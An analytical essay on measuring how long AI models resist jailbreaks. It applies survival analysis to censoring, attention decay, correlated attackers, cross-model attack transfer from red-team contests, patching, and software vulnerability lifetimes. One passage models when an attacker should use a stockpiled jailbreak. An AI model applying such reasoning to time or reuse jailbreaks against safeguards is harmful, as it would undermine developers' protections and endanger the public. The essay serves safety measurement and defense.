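An analyst who leaves out q, the share of models jailbroken at release, can mistake a light tail for a heavy one. Suppose q is 50% and the remaining models have a constant hazard, with a median survival time of 100 days. Survival across all models is 50% after one day and 25% after 100 days. A Weibull curve through those two points has k = 0.15 and gives 14% survival at 1,000 days, but the true figure is 0.05%.

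Recorded waits of zero also make the Weibull curve hard to fit. When k is below 1, the Weibull density is infinite at time zero, so a single wait of zero makes the likelihood infinite for every such k. Replacing zero with an hour or a minute avoids the infinity, but then the estimate depends on the value chosen. It is safer to estimate q from the share of models jailbroken at release and to fit the curve to the others.

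### Who announces what, and when

Outsiders have more reason to announce a quick success than a failed search. Suppose models have a constant hazard and a median wait of 60 days, and journalists report a jailbreak only if it comes in the first week after launch. The reports would then cover only about 8% of the models, with an average wait of about 3.5 days. The short waits in the table above could come from weak safeguards, this kind of selection or both.

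Developers have an incentive to report how long their models withstood attack. Anthropic's statement on the Fable 5 suspension, for example, mentions thousands of hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. A dataset that combined successes announced by attackers with failures reported by developers would mix very short waits with long censored ones. Fitting one distribution to both would exaggerate the spread of waiting times and make the tail look heavier than it is.

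Some people who find a jailbreak announce it but withhold the prompt. In July 2026 a researcher did this with a universal jailbreak that worked on several companies' models. The discovery is therefore left-censored, and outsiders cannot check which later models the prompt still breaks.

Other jailbreaks go unrecorded because they are hard to report. AI Frontiers argued in August 2026 that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies about them. About a month earlier, Anthropic had opened a programme on HackerOne, a security reporting platform, to collect reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5.

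Malicious attackers may have a reason to stay silent until a better model comes out. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* sets out a simple model of the decision. An attacker has a working jailbreak and chooses how many months, w, to wait before using it. The chance that it still works halves every L months, because developers improve their safeguards and other people may find and report the same technique. Meanwhile AI capabilities double every D months, and each doubling adds as much value as the attacker could get today. The expected value of waiting is

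U(w) = 2^(−w/L) × (1 + w/D)

The first factor falls with time and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 + w/D = L/(D ln 2), so the best wait is

w = L/ln 2 − D

or zero if this is negative. Waiting pays only if the jailbreak's half-life L is more than about 0.69 times the doubling time D.

The article sets D at 4.3 months, which is the evaluation organisation METR's estimate of how long it takes for the length of tasks AI can complete to double. If the half-life is three months, the attacker should use the jailbreak almost immediately. The best wait is 4.4 months if the half-life is six months, and 13 months if it is a year.

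The gain from waiting can be small. With a half-life of six months, the best wait is 4.4 months, which raises the expected value by only 22% and carries a 40% chance that the jailbreak stops working in the meantime. This calculation includes no penalty for delay. If the attacker discounts future gains by 5% a month, the best wait drops to 1.7 months.

The argument also assumes that attackers are strategic and that developers respond to the attacks they discover, though the article says some developers may not. If an attacker could use a jailbreak repeatedly without anyone noticing, there would be little reason to save it. The growth of value matters too. Value might grow faster than one unit per doubling, which would favour longer waits, or it might level off. The article's author thinks it reasonably likely that well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but offers this as a judgement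 rather than an observation.

If attackers do wait, they distort the records of two models. Someone might find a jailbreak for one model, save it for a year and then use it on the successor's launch day. The older model would be recorded as never jailbroken and the newer one as jailbroken immediately. The records would then have too many very long waits and too many waits of zero.

### How fading attention creates a heavy tail

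Even complete and honest records of dates can have a heavy tail that owes nothing to the safeguards. Imagine that each hour of work on a new model has a 1 in 5,000 chance of producing a jailbreak, however much work has gone before. Attackers put in 10,000 hours a day at the launch and then lose interest, so that after t days they are working at a rate of 10,000/(1 + t) hours a day. The hazard per day is the effort multiplied by the hazard per hour:

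h(t) = (10,000/(1 + t)) × (1/5,000) = 2/(1 + t)

This is the hazard of a Lomax distribution with α = 2 and λ = 1 day. The survival function is

S(t) = 1/(1 + t)²

| Days since release | Hours of work per day | Total hours so far | Hazard per day | Models still unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| 1 | 5,000 | 6,931 | 1 | 25% |
| 9 | 1,000 | 23,026 | 0.2 | 1% |
| 99 | 100 | 46,052 | 0.02 | 0.01% |

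The total effort by day t is E = 10,000 × ln(1 + t) hours. Survival is exp(−E/5,000), an ordinary exponential, so the searches have a light tail when measured in hours of effort, even though they have a power-law tail when measured in days.

The tail index α in this example is the chance of success per hour multiplied by the effort at launch, so it depends partly on how famous the model is. A less famous model might be equally hard to jailbreak but attract a tenth of the effort, starting at 1,000 hours a day. Its α would be 0.2, its mean wait would be infinite, and it would have a 31% chance of remaining unbroken after a year, compared with less than 1 in 100,000 for the famous model.

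Other patterns of attention give different tails. If effort starts at 1,000 hours a day and halves every week, the total is about 10,100 hours, and 13% of models are never jailbroken, even though a long enough search would jailbreak any of them. If effort drops at first but settles at a steady level, the tail is eventually exponential.

A long quiet period therefore gives little protection if attention returns. After 30 quiet days in the main example, the median further wait is about 13 days if interest continues to fade, but about 8 hours if attackers go back to spending 10,000 hours a day on the model. Hall expected such a return when Fable 5 came back online, with tens of thousands of researchers trying their techniques on it.

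Fading attention is a third explanation for a falling hazard, besides weaker models being broken first and attackers running out of ideas. All three can produce the same Lomax curve in calendar time, so an analyst can't tell them apart from a list of dates. An analyst who also knew how many hours people spent on attacks each day could remove the effect of attention by plotting survival against cumulative hours. If the tail remained heavy, the cause would have to be differences among the models or attackers running out of ideas.

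### What a usable register would record

A register would have to enter every model on its release date, because entering models only after someone reports a jailbreak would leave out those with no reported jailbreak. It would also need to record each model's dates of first tester access, public release, safeguard changes and any suspension, so that analysts could choose when to start measuring and exclude periods when nobody could attack the model.

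The register should record separate dates for each jailbreak's discovery, report to the developer, publication and fix. When a finder can't date the discovery, the last failed attempt and the first confirmed success give an interval that can be included in the likelihood for censored waits. Each entry should also record the model that produced the output, the version of the safeguards, and whether the technique was new or came from an existing catalogue.

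CNAS proposes that two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, run a standing process to take in jailbreak reports, reproduce the attacks and test them on other companies' models. The two bodies would judge severity by how many requests a jailbreak covers, whether it works in long agentic tasks, how dangerous the results are and how widely people can obtain it. Recording these four judgements separately would let analysts apply their own definition of the event later. Independent reproduction would also help with disputes like the one over Pliny's claim.

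But an intake system for jailbreaks collects only successes. Estimating a hazard also requires the register to include failed searches and the hours spent on them. Bounty organisers and testing firms could supply these for their own participants. For everyone else, developers would have to estimate effort from usage logs, as Sharma and colleagues did for their bounty. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customer data for 30 days to study and block jailbreaks, so it could count suspected attempts per day over that period. The count would miss attackers Anthropic fails to recognise, including those whose jailbreaks work best.

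## Why a crowd of attackers is not a set of independent searches

Even with a complete register of searches, it would be a mistake to treat them as independent, because attackers face the same safeguards, know many of the same techniques and read one another's posts. The time to the first jailbreak is the time taken by the fastest search. It has a heavy tail only if the searches tend to fail together.

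### The shortest of many waits

Suppose each attacker working alone has a Lomax wait with α = 1 and λ = 100 hours, which gives an even chance of success within 100 hours. Constant rates drawn from a gamma distribution produce this curve, as shown earlier with the gamma mixture. The wait until the first of n attackers succeeds depends on whether each attacker has a separate rate or all attackers share one rate that depends on the model.

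With separate rates, the waits are independent, and the chance that nobody has succeeded by time t is a product of n equal chances:

S(t)^n = (λ/(λ + t))^(nα)

This is a Lomax distribution with index nα. For 100 attackers, the index is 100 and the mean wait, λ/(nα − 1), is about an hour. The tail is still formally a power law, but very long waits almost never occur.

With one rate r for everybody, the chance that n people all fail for t hours is exp(−rt)^n, or exp(−r × nt). That is also the chance that one person fails for nt hours. Averaging over the possible values of r gives

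S(nt) = (λ/(λ + nt))^α = ((λ/n)/(λ/n + t))^α

The index stays at α and only the scale shrinks, from λ to λ/n, so a model's chance of surviving n attackers until time t equals its chance of surviving one attacker until time nt.

| 100 attackers | Separate rates | One shared rate |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the first jailbreak | 42 minutes | 1 hour |
| Nothing found after 5 hours | 0.8% | 17% |
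| Nothing found after 100 hours | 2^(−100), practically never | 1% |
| Median further wait after 100 quiet hours | 1.4 hours | 101 hours |

The medians are close, so a short test would hardly distinguish the two cases. An analyst needs to time several attackers on the same model, because a lone attacker's wait has the same distribution in both cases, no matter how many models are tested.

Statisticians call the common rate a *shared frailty*. Engineers met the same problem in machines whose parts share an environment. Lindley and Singpurwalla (1986) pointed out in *Multivariate distributions for the life lengths of components of a system* that a harsh environment makes all the parts fail early, so treating their failures as independent is often wrong. Nayak (1987) derived a joint Lomax distribution for such parts in *Multivariate Lomax distribution* by mixing exponentials, as above.

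### Attackers who share part of their rate

Real attackers face the same model but differ in skill and ideas. The tail depends on how those differences combine with the model's strength.

Skill may multiply the model's rate, so that an attacker twice as skilled succeeds twice as fast on every model. The crowd's total rate is then the model's rate times the sum of everyone's skill. In a large crowd that sum varies little, so the result is almost the same as if all attackers shared one rate. Even if skill follows an exponential distribution, 100 attackers still have about a 17% chance of finding nothing in 5 hours and a 1% chance of finding nothing in 100 hours.

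Alternatively, each attacker may have a private route that works however strong the model is against everyone else. An attacker's rate is then a common part plus a private part. If these follow gamma distributions with the same λ and with indices α₀ and α₁, the chance that nobody has succeeded is

(λ/(λ + nt))^α₀ × (λ/(λ + t))^(nα₁)

The tail index is α₀ + nα₁, so even a small private component α₁ has a large effect in a large crowd. With α₀ = 0.9 and α₁ = 0.1, the chance of 5 quiet hours is 12%, close to the shared case, but the chance of 100 quiet hours is about 1 in 65,000. *Dirichlet sub-mixtures* (2026) describes a wider family of Lomax waits that can share some of their gamma factors.

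The evidence is mixed on which pattern fits better. In FAR.AI's tests, expert guidance multiplied the success rate on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but produced no successes on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. That is the expected result if skill multiplies the model's rate. However, the UK AI Security Institute broke GPT-5.6 within hours using other methods and privileged access, which looks more like a private route.

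### When one find changes everyone's chances

Under shared frailty, one attacker's jailbreak raises the estimated rate of further jailbreaks, even if that attacker does not share the method. After T hours of combined searching without a jailbreak, the estimated rate is α/(λ + T). A jailbreak at that moment raises it to (α + 1)/(λ + T), which is double when α = 1. Only the estimate changes, because the other attackers are no better equipped than before.

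If the first attacker to find a jailbreak publishes the technique, the other attackers become more likely to succeed. This is contagion, and it can badly distort an estimated hazard. Suppose 100 attackers each have a rate of 0.0005 per hour, so the first find takes 20 hours on average. The finder then publishes, and everyone else's rate jumps to 0.05. By the time all 100 have succeeded, they have spent a total of about 3,980 hours. Dividing finds by hours gives 0.025 per hour, 50 times the true rate for an attacker without help. Censoring every other search at publication recovers the correct rate of 0.0005, because it leaves one find in 2,000 hours.

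Contagion also occurs in organized groups. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, researchers at Cambridge found that the militant group Boko Haram trains members across its cells to jailbreak language models. A register that dates confidential reports and publication separately could help distinguish contagion from frailty. If further finds followed publication but not confidential reports, that would point to contagion.

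Attackers who don't communicate waste effort on the same ideas. If each attacker tries 50 techniques at random from a list of 1,000 known ones, the tenth attacker adds on average about 32 untried techniques, the fiftieth about 4 and the hundredth fewer than one. Together, 100 attackers make 5,000 trials but cover only about 994 techniques. Twenty attackers who divided the list between them would cover all of it, and if nothing on it worked, only a new technique could jailbreak the model.

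A new method may break many models at once. *Use of stochastic orders and statistical dependence in error analysis* (2025) describes a standard way to model this, due to Marshall and Olkin, in which independent shocks strike single components or groups of them. Suppose ten AI models each take 100 days on average to be jailbroken. If their waits are independent, the chance that all ten are jailbroken within 30 days is about 1 in 730,000. If half of each model's hazard comes from methods that break all ten, the chance is 14%. But the first jailbreak of any of the ten then takes 18 days on average instead of 10, because there are fewer separate ways for one to happen.

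Shared luck does not always make the tail heavy. Singpurwalla and Youngren (1989), in *Multivariate Life Distributions Induced by Gamma Process Environments*, studied parts whose common environment changes as they run. In a gamma process, the accumulated hazard grows in random jumps, much as it might if new methods kept reaching all attackers at once. With parameters a and b, the chance that n attackers all fail for t hours is

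(b/(b + n))^(at)

This is exponential in t. With b = 1 and a = 0.01 per hour, one attacker again has a median wait of 100 hours, and 100 attackers have a 1% chance of finding nothing in 100 hours, the same as with a shared frailty. After 1,000 hours, that chance is practically zero here but 0.1% with the frailty. A crowd's wait can have a power-law tail only if the model's resistance lasts, because a run of bad luck that affects everyone eventually ends.

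### How far attacks carry over

Most large measurements of attack transfer come from contests in which people try to make AI agents break their instructions. Not all of these violations are strictly jailbreaks, but the contests show how often an attack that beats one model also beats another.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long contest run by the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and over 62,000 succeeded. The researchers then tried 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models. Attacks carried over especially well between models from the same developer, and from robust models to weaker ones. They also worked on two models outside the contest. One reusable attack succeeded in 45% to 58% of scenarios on three Google models and in 33% on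 models from Cohere and Meta. Zou and colleagues warn of "correlated failures" across AI systems.

A later contest measured the difference between strong and weak models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model in the contest. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded 0% of the time on Opus. Attacks often failed when rerun even on the model they had originally beaten, with success rates of 50% or a little more on some models, so the Opus attacks lost little when transferred to other models. Finding an attack on the strongest model can therefore shorten the time until many others are broken, but success against a weak model is little evidence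 about the strongest. Participants could adapt attacks from one model to another, which may have inflated these rates.

The same contest gives limited evidence of how techniques spread over time. Successes mostly grew in proportion to attempts, but on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 they rose sharply when participants found broadly reusable attacks. The most general group of attacks had 63 nearly identical members, all supplied by one person, and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

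Transfer looks much weaker in *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026). Uchibeke, whose company develops payment controls for AI agents, replayed attacks against 14 models. The attacks came from a public contest in which people tried to make a banking agent pay someone it was not allowed to pay. Of the 2,809 attacks on the levels with a restricted list of recipients, 73 worked against at least one model when Uchibeke replayed the full conversation. Of those 73, 33 worked against only one model, and none worked against more than five.

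Even so, the outcomes are far from independent. Those 73 attacks succeeded 130 times in total. An attack that worked on one model worked on any given other model about 9% of the time, compared with a success rate of 0.35% across all attacks and models. Almost all of the dependence comes from a single family of attacks, which produced 111 of the 130 successes.

A controlled experiment helps explain why related models fail together. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models to refuse harmful requests and gave them about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. For each pair of models, they measured how closely the two models' success rates matched across prompts.

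| What the two models share | Correlation between prompts' success rates | Reliable jailbreaks that are also reliable on the other model |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75% |
| The same data, but separate pretraining runs | 0.811 | 61% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 59% |

Two releases built on one pretrained model are therefore nearly the same target. A new run of pretraining, the long first stage of training before a developer teaches the model to refuse, changes the target even if the data stay the same. The largest of these models had only 1 billion parameters, and nearly all of them had the same safety training, so models from rival companies may have less in common than the bottom row suggests.

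### Counting models that are not independent

Ordinary confidence intervals treat each model as a separate piece of evidence, so they are too narrow when models share a developer or an attacker. If models come in groups of m and outcomes within a group have correlation ρ, the variance of an average is larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The UK institute, for example, has studied more than 30 systems. If it had broken 30 independent ones, the 95% upper limit on the share of resistant systems, calculated as before, would be 10%. If the 30 came from six developers, with five systems each and a correlation of 0.5 between systems from the same developer, they would provide about as much information as ten independent systems, and the limit would be 26%.

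A shared-frailty model builds the grouping into the analysis. *General Semiparametric Shared Frailty Model Estimation and Simulation with frailtySurv* (2017) traces the method to Clayton's work in 1978 and gives the example of hard drives, whose lifetimes depend on the quality of the product line. For jailbreaks, every model from developer i would have the hazard

uᵢ × h₀(t) × exp(βx)

This is the Cox model with one extra factor, the developer's frailty uᵢ, and with x now describing features such as the type of safeguard. Given uᵢ, the waits are independent. Analysts usually let uᵢ follow a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 1/γ. Suppose a developer's models have had d jailbreaks, when an average developer's would have had H over the same hours of attack. The estimate of the frailty is then

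(γ + d)/(γ + H)

With γ = 2 and H = 4, a developer with no jailbreaks gets an estimate of 0.33, and one with eight gets 1.67. The formula pulls both estimates towards 1 because four expected jailbreaks provide little evidence. Analysts can also nest one frailty inside another, so that models from the same developer can differ too.

The gamma distribution is convenient, but *Shared Frailty Methods for Complex Survival Data* (2022) notes that it restricts the form of the dependence. For example, a find by one attacker must raise the estimate for the others by the same factor whether it comes early or late in the search. *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data* (Balan and Putter, 2019) shows that when groups are small, a known feature whose effect changes over time can look like frailty. Most developers have only a few models on record, so the safeguard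 discussed earlier, which stops only simple attacks and could be mistaken for sorting, could also be mistaken for frailty.

Resampling by developer requires fewer assumptions. The analyst draws developers at random with replacement, includes all the models from each developer drawn, and recalculates the survival curve. The analyst repeats this a thousand times or more and uses the spread of the results to calculate the interval.

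In FAR.AI's results, the uncertainty depends heavily on whether models or developers are the unit of analysis. Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, the older Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none on two Claude models or two GPT models, which makes three models out of seven, or 43%. Resampling the seven models gives a 95% interval from 14% to 86%. Resampling the four developers gives 0% to 100%, because one draw in 16 contains only developers for whose models no universal jailbreak was found, and another one in 16 contains only developers whose models were all jailbroken. Four developers are too few for the method to work well, but the wide interval fairly reflects how little we can learn from them about developers in general.

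Attacks also cluster by participant and session. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, the most active 50 of 464 participants produced about 88% of the activity. In Uchibeke's data, 140 forbidden payments came from only 24 of 790 attack sessions, and one session produced 67 of them. When Uchibeke added an automatic check on every payment, none of 69,297 trials led to a forbidden payment. If the trials were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.0043% per trial. Uchibeke prefers to count sessions, which gives an upper limit of 3/790, or 0.38% per session.

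Resampling by developer can't correct for one team having attacked every model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies says the institute's team has spent two years on universal jailbreaks, working with most of the leading developers. Its jailbreak times therefore all reflect that team's strengths and weaknesses. Several teams would have to attack the same models without exchanging notes to separate the strength of the models from the habits of the attackers.

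## What patching does to the clock, and what software records show

Attackers and developers both learn from jailbreaks. When somebody reports one, the developer can usually patch the safeguards, so attackers soon face a slightly different system. An analyst therefore needs to record the time from release to the first jailbreak, from each discovery to its repair, and from each repair to the next discovery.

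Suppose someone finds a jailbreak 40 days after a model's release, the developer repairs it 7 days later, and someone finds a second jailbreak 13 days after the repair. A list of discovery dates gives gaps of 40 and 20 days. The 20-day gap consists of 7 days when a known jailbreak worked and 13 days of searching against repaired safeguards.

Repair time depends on how fast people report jailbreaks and how fast the developer responds, and it can matter as much as the strength of the safeguards. If, on average, repairs take R days and the next discovery comes A days after each repair, a known jailbreak works R/(A + R) of the time. With R = 7 and A = 13, that is 35%. Cutting the repair time to one day would reduce the share to 7%, even if the safeguards were no harder to break. In the Fable 5 episode, the repair came 20 days after Amazon's report to officials, but Anthropic had suspended access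 for most of that time.

### A fresh start or no change

To predict the next discovery, an analyst has to assume how the patch affected the hazard. Reliability engineers use two limiting cases. A *fresh start* returns the hazard to its value at release, as if the developer had installed a new system. After a *minimal repair*, the hazard continues from where it was, as when a mechanic replaces one hose in an old engine.

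These assumptions can give very different forecasts. With a Lomax hazard of 1/(10 + t) per hour, the median wait for the first discovery is 10 hours. If that discovery comes after 100 hours, a fresh start resets the hazard to 0.1 per hour, and the median wait for the next discovery is again 10 hours. A minimal repair leaves the hazard at 1/110, or about 0.009 per hour, and the median wait is 110 hours. When the hazard falls over time, a fresh start is bad for the developer, because a rebuilt system may again contain the kind of easy flaw that earlier searching had ruled out.

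The forecast for a minimal repair also depends on why the hazard was falling. The 110-hour figure applies if all models are alike and the search gets harder. If each model instead has its own constant but unknown rate, finding a jailbreak doubles the estimated rate, as with shared frailty. After a patch that changes nothing, the estimated rate is 2/110 per hour and the median wait is 46 hours.

### Repairing flaws one at a time

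Most patches probably fall between these extremes, since they remove one weakness and leave others. Software engineers have modelled this process since the 1970s. In the Jelinski-Moranda model, a program starts with N flaws, and searchers find each of them at the same rate φ. Every discovery leads to a perfect repair, so after i repairs the hazard is

(N − i) × φ

Each repair therefore lowers the hazard by the same amount.

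Littlewood, who later worked with Strigini on aircraft software, published a model in 1981 that lets the flaws differ. Each flaw's rate comes from a gamma distribution with parameters α and β. By the algebra used earlier for pooled models, a flaw that nobody has found after t hours has an expected rate of α/(β + t). With N − i flaws left, the hazard is

(N − i) × α/(β + t)

With 20 flaws, α = 1 and β = 10 hours, the hazard starts at 20 × 1/10, or 2 per hour. If five flaws have been repaired by hour 20, it is 15 × 1/30, or 0.5 per hour. Five repairs would be unusually few, since with these parameters searchers should find about 13 flaws by then. For comparison, each flaw in the table's Jelinski-Moranda model has a rate of 0.1 per hour.

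| Hazard per hour | Jelinski-Moranda | Littlewood |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Hour 20, after 5 repairs | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Hour 20, after 13 repairs | 0.7 | 0.23 |

The Littlewood hazard falls faster because of sorting, this time among flaws instead of models. Searchers tend to find the easy flaws first, so the flaws left at hour 20 have an average rate of 0.033, a third of the original average. A repair near the start therefore lowers the hazard by about 0.1 per hour, but one at hour 20 lowers it by only 0.033.

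Repairs can also make the tail heavier. After i repairs at time t, the chance that the next s hours pass without a discovery is

((β + t)/(β + t + s))^((N − i)α)

The wait for the next discovery follows a Lomax distribution whose tail index, (N − i)α, shrinks with each repair. In the example, the index starts at 20, and the chance of no discovery in the first five hours is 0.03%. If one flaw remains at hour 100, the index is 1, the median wait is 110 hours and the mean is infinite. The same safeguards can therefore have very short waits when new and a heavy tail after many repairs.

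All of this assumes that each patch removes a whole flaw and adds none. Suppose instead that the five patches were so narrow that all five flaws remain. Their discovery shows that they are easier to find than average, so each has an expected rate of 2/30 per hour. The total hazard at hour 20 is then 0.83 per hour instead of 0.5, and it would be higher still if attackers started with small variations on the attacks the developer had just blocked.

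The later a patch introduces a new flaw, the more the added risk outweighs the benefit of the repair. No one has yet searched for the new flaw, so its expected rate is the original 0.1 per hour. At hour 20, each repair lowers the hazard by a third of that, so patching weakens the system if more than one patch in three adds a flaw. At hour 100, the threshold is one patch in 11.

### When a patch ends the observation

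Some analysts may prefer to treat each patched version as a new system. If nobody jailbreaks a version before the developer replaces it, its wait is censored at the date of the patch. The censoring causes no bias if the developer patches on a fixed schedule, but it is informative if patches follow reports of partial success.

The bias can be large. Suppose testers take 10 hours on average to find a partial jailbreak and another 10 to extend it into a universal one, so the true average wait is 20 hours. The developer patches 80% of the partial jailbreaks as soon as they are found, choosing them without regard to how close the testers are to a universal one. Across 100 versions, testers spend 1,000 hours finding partial jailbreaks and another 200 hours extending the 20 that the developer did not patch. An analyst who treats the patched versions as ordinary censored searches counts 20 universal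 jailbreaks in 1,200 hours and estimates an average wait of 60 hours.

Recording the partial finds solves the problem in this example. The analyst can estimate each stage separately. Finding 100 partial jailbreaks took 1,000 hours, and turning 20 of them into universal ones took 200 hours, so each stage averages 10 hours and the total is 20 hours. If the developer patches because someone has confidentially reported a universal jailbreak, the wait is not censored, because the discovery happened on or before the date of the report.

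### How long software flaws stay secret

Public data on repeated repairs to AI models are scarce, so researchers often turn to software, where records go back decades. The most direct use of survival analysis is *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study of 207 exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of software flaws. Ablon and Bogart obtained the data from a private group they call BUSBY. The exploits relied on *zero-day vulnerabilities*, flaws with no publicly released fix.

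Ablon and Bogart started the clock when the group found a flaw and stopped it when an outsider found the same flaw and made it public. They therefore measured how long a flaw stays secret after one team finds it, not how long it takes to find a program's first flaw after release.

Ablon and Bogart used 127 of the exploits for the survival analysis, and outsiders had exposed 63 of these by the end of the study in 2016. The Kaplan-Meier median survival time was 5.07 years, with a 95% interval from 3.71 to 7.55. A quarter of the flaws were public within 1.51 years, and a quarter lasted more than 9.53 years. They found no significant difference by type of flaw, platform or type of exploit, or between open and closed source code, but they warn that the sample may have been too small to detect one.

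To estimate the mean, they had to extend the curve beyond the data. They judged the hazard to be roughly constant and fitted an exponential with a hazard of 0.145 per year, which gives a mean of 6.9 years. A constant hazard fits their year-by-year counts less well than this judgment suggests. Each hazard below is the number of flaws exposed divided by the approximate years of observation.

| Years since the group found the flaw | Secret at the start | Exposed during the period | Hazard per year |
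|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 127 | 26 | 0.23 |
| 1 to 5 | 96 | 29 | 0.11 |
| 5 to 11 | 34 | 8 | 0.12 |

The hazard was about twice as high in the first year as afterwards. If the true hazard were constant, a difference this large would arise less than 1% of the time. Ablon and Bogart mention a sharp early decline in survival, and all their fitted curves are too high in the first two years. The data show no further fall in the hazard after the first year. This looks more like a mixture whose hazard settles at a steady rate, giving an exponential tail, than like a power law. But with only eight exposures after year five, the late hazard could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.24 per year, so a slow decline is also possible.

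The choice of exploits also makes the tail look lighter. Ablon and Bogart left out 13 "immortal" exploits for products that no longer receive updates, because survival analysis normally covers things that will eventually fail. They also left out 21 whose flaws disappeared when programmers revised the code for other reasons. The data also exclude an estimated 20 to 30 exploits from the later years because of current operations, and exploits still in use are likely to be secret.

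Ablon and Bogart also estimated the *collision rate*, the share of a stockpile that outsiders find and disclose. It depends heavily on how often the owner discards the exposed flaws:

| How often the owner clears out exposed flaws | Share exposed |
|---|---|
| Every 90 days | 0.87% (median) |
| Every year | 5.76% (median) |
| Once, after 14 years | 40% |

The yearly figure of 5.76% is lower than the roughly 13% of secret flaws that outsiders would expose each year at a hazard of 0.145, but the two calculations cover different things. The 5.76% is a median across years, and the stockpile includes exploits of uncertain status and those that code revisions had disabled. The survival curve is a better guide to whether a newly found flaw will stay secret for a year, and it shows that about 21% had become public by then.

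Even the survival curve includes only public rediscoveries. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government secrecy worry more about foreign agencies finding the same flaws and keeping them secret. Public records of jailbreaks have the same gap, since they omit attackers who privately hold the same jailbreak.

### Whether software runs out of flaws

The repair models assume that a program has a limited number of flaws, which repairs gradually remove. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), tested this on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security. For each of 140 flaws reported over 7.5 years, they identified the version that introduced it. Of these flaws, 87 were already present in the study's first version, released in May 1998.

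Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. The decline was slow, and half of the reported original flaws took more than 2.6 years to find. Since some flaws were still undiscovered, the true median lifetime is longer.

Ozment and Schechter tried seven models of how software improves with repair. Only Musa's logarithmic model passed their tests of fit and prediction, and exponential models did not fit the data. In Musa's model, the rate of discovery falls along a hyperbola, as the Lomax hazard does. They estimated that the rate fell from one flaw every 20 days to one every 42, and that people had found 68% of the original flaws by the end of the study period.

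The estimated number of flaws left depends on the model. If all the original flaws had been equally easy to find, as in the Jelinski-Moranda model, the drop from 58 to 28 would imply about 26 still hidden. Ozment and Schechter's estimate implies about 42. Both estimates assume steady search effort, but vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched, for how long or with what skill. The same decline could have occurred because people lost interest in old code.

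In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla had earlier reached a less hopeful conclusion. The data did not rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods, and three of the four operating systems showed no convincing sign of a decline. Ozment and Schechter attribute the disagreement partly to Rescorla's database, which did not reliably record when each flaw entered the code. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD analysis to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both programs became less vulnerable with time, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

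The decline may not begin at release. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) studied the period from a version's release to the disclosure of its fourth vulnerability and found what they call a honeymoon. *Blood in the Water*, by Clark, Blaze and Smith, summarises this as attackers taking considerably longer to make their first discoveries than later ones, even though the first flaws are presumably the easiest to find. In a decade of data on open and closed software, Clark and colleagues found that factors outside the software affected the rate of discovery much more than the software's quality did.

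Neither repair model can produce a honeymoon, because in both the hazard is highest at the start. A honeymoon could occur because attackers need time to learn the system. Suppose they spend 10 hours learning a program with 20 equal flaws, and then find each flaw at a rate of 0.1 per hour. The first discovery takes 10.5 hours on average, and the second takes about another half hour. An analyst who started the clock at release would see a rising hazard, even though each repair made the program safer. OpenBSD would not show this pattern clearly, because it was already an established system when the study began, and its developers had repaired many flaws without reporting them.

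Lifetimes measured from the code itself are harder to use for estimating the tail. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), by Alexopoulos and colleagues, examined free and open-source projects and found no evidence that programmers were introducing significantly fewer flaws over time. The flaws were on average younger than ordinary code. But a flaw's lifetime is recorded only if somebody finds the flaw. If lifetimes followed a power law with α = 1 and a median of four years, 17% of flaws would still be hidden after 20 years, and the recorded lifetimes could look exponential because those flaws would be missing.

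### Repairs to AI safeguards

Several of these patterns have parallels in AI models. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. Its data run from February to December 2023 and include about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones. About 900 of the jailbreak prompts came from dated posts on internet forums and similar sites. The other 3,000 simulate daily use, based on votes for 76 jailbreaks on a public website, so their dates reflect when a jailbreak was popular more than when it was discovered.

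The researchers trained one detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. They retrained another every week, using its own classifications as labels. They set both to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts.

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught, whole period | Jailbreaks caught, last month |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once | 95.8% | 94.5% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Measured in attempts, this difference is large. If each jailbreak had an independent chance of evading detection, an attacker choosing prompts at random from the data would have a 50% chance of getting one past the fixed detector within about 16 tries, and past the retrained one within about 230. The model may still not comply with a prompt that passes the detector. In the last month, monthly retraining did as well as weekly retraining, so retraining more often mattered little when the attacks changed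 slowly.

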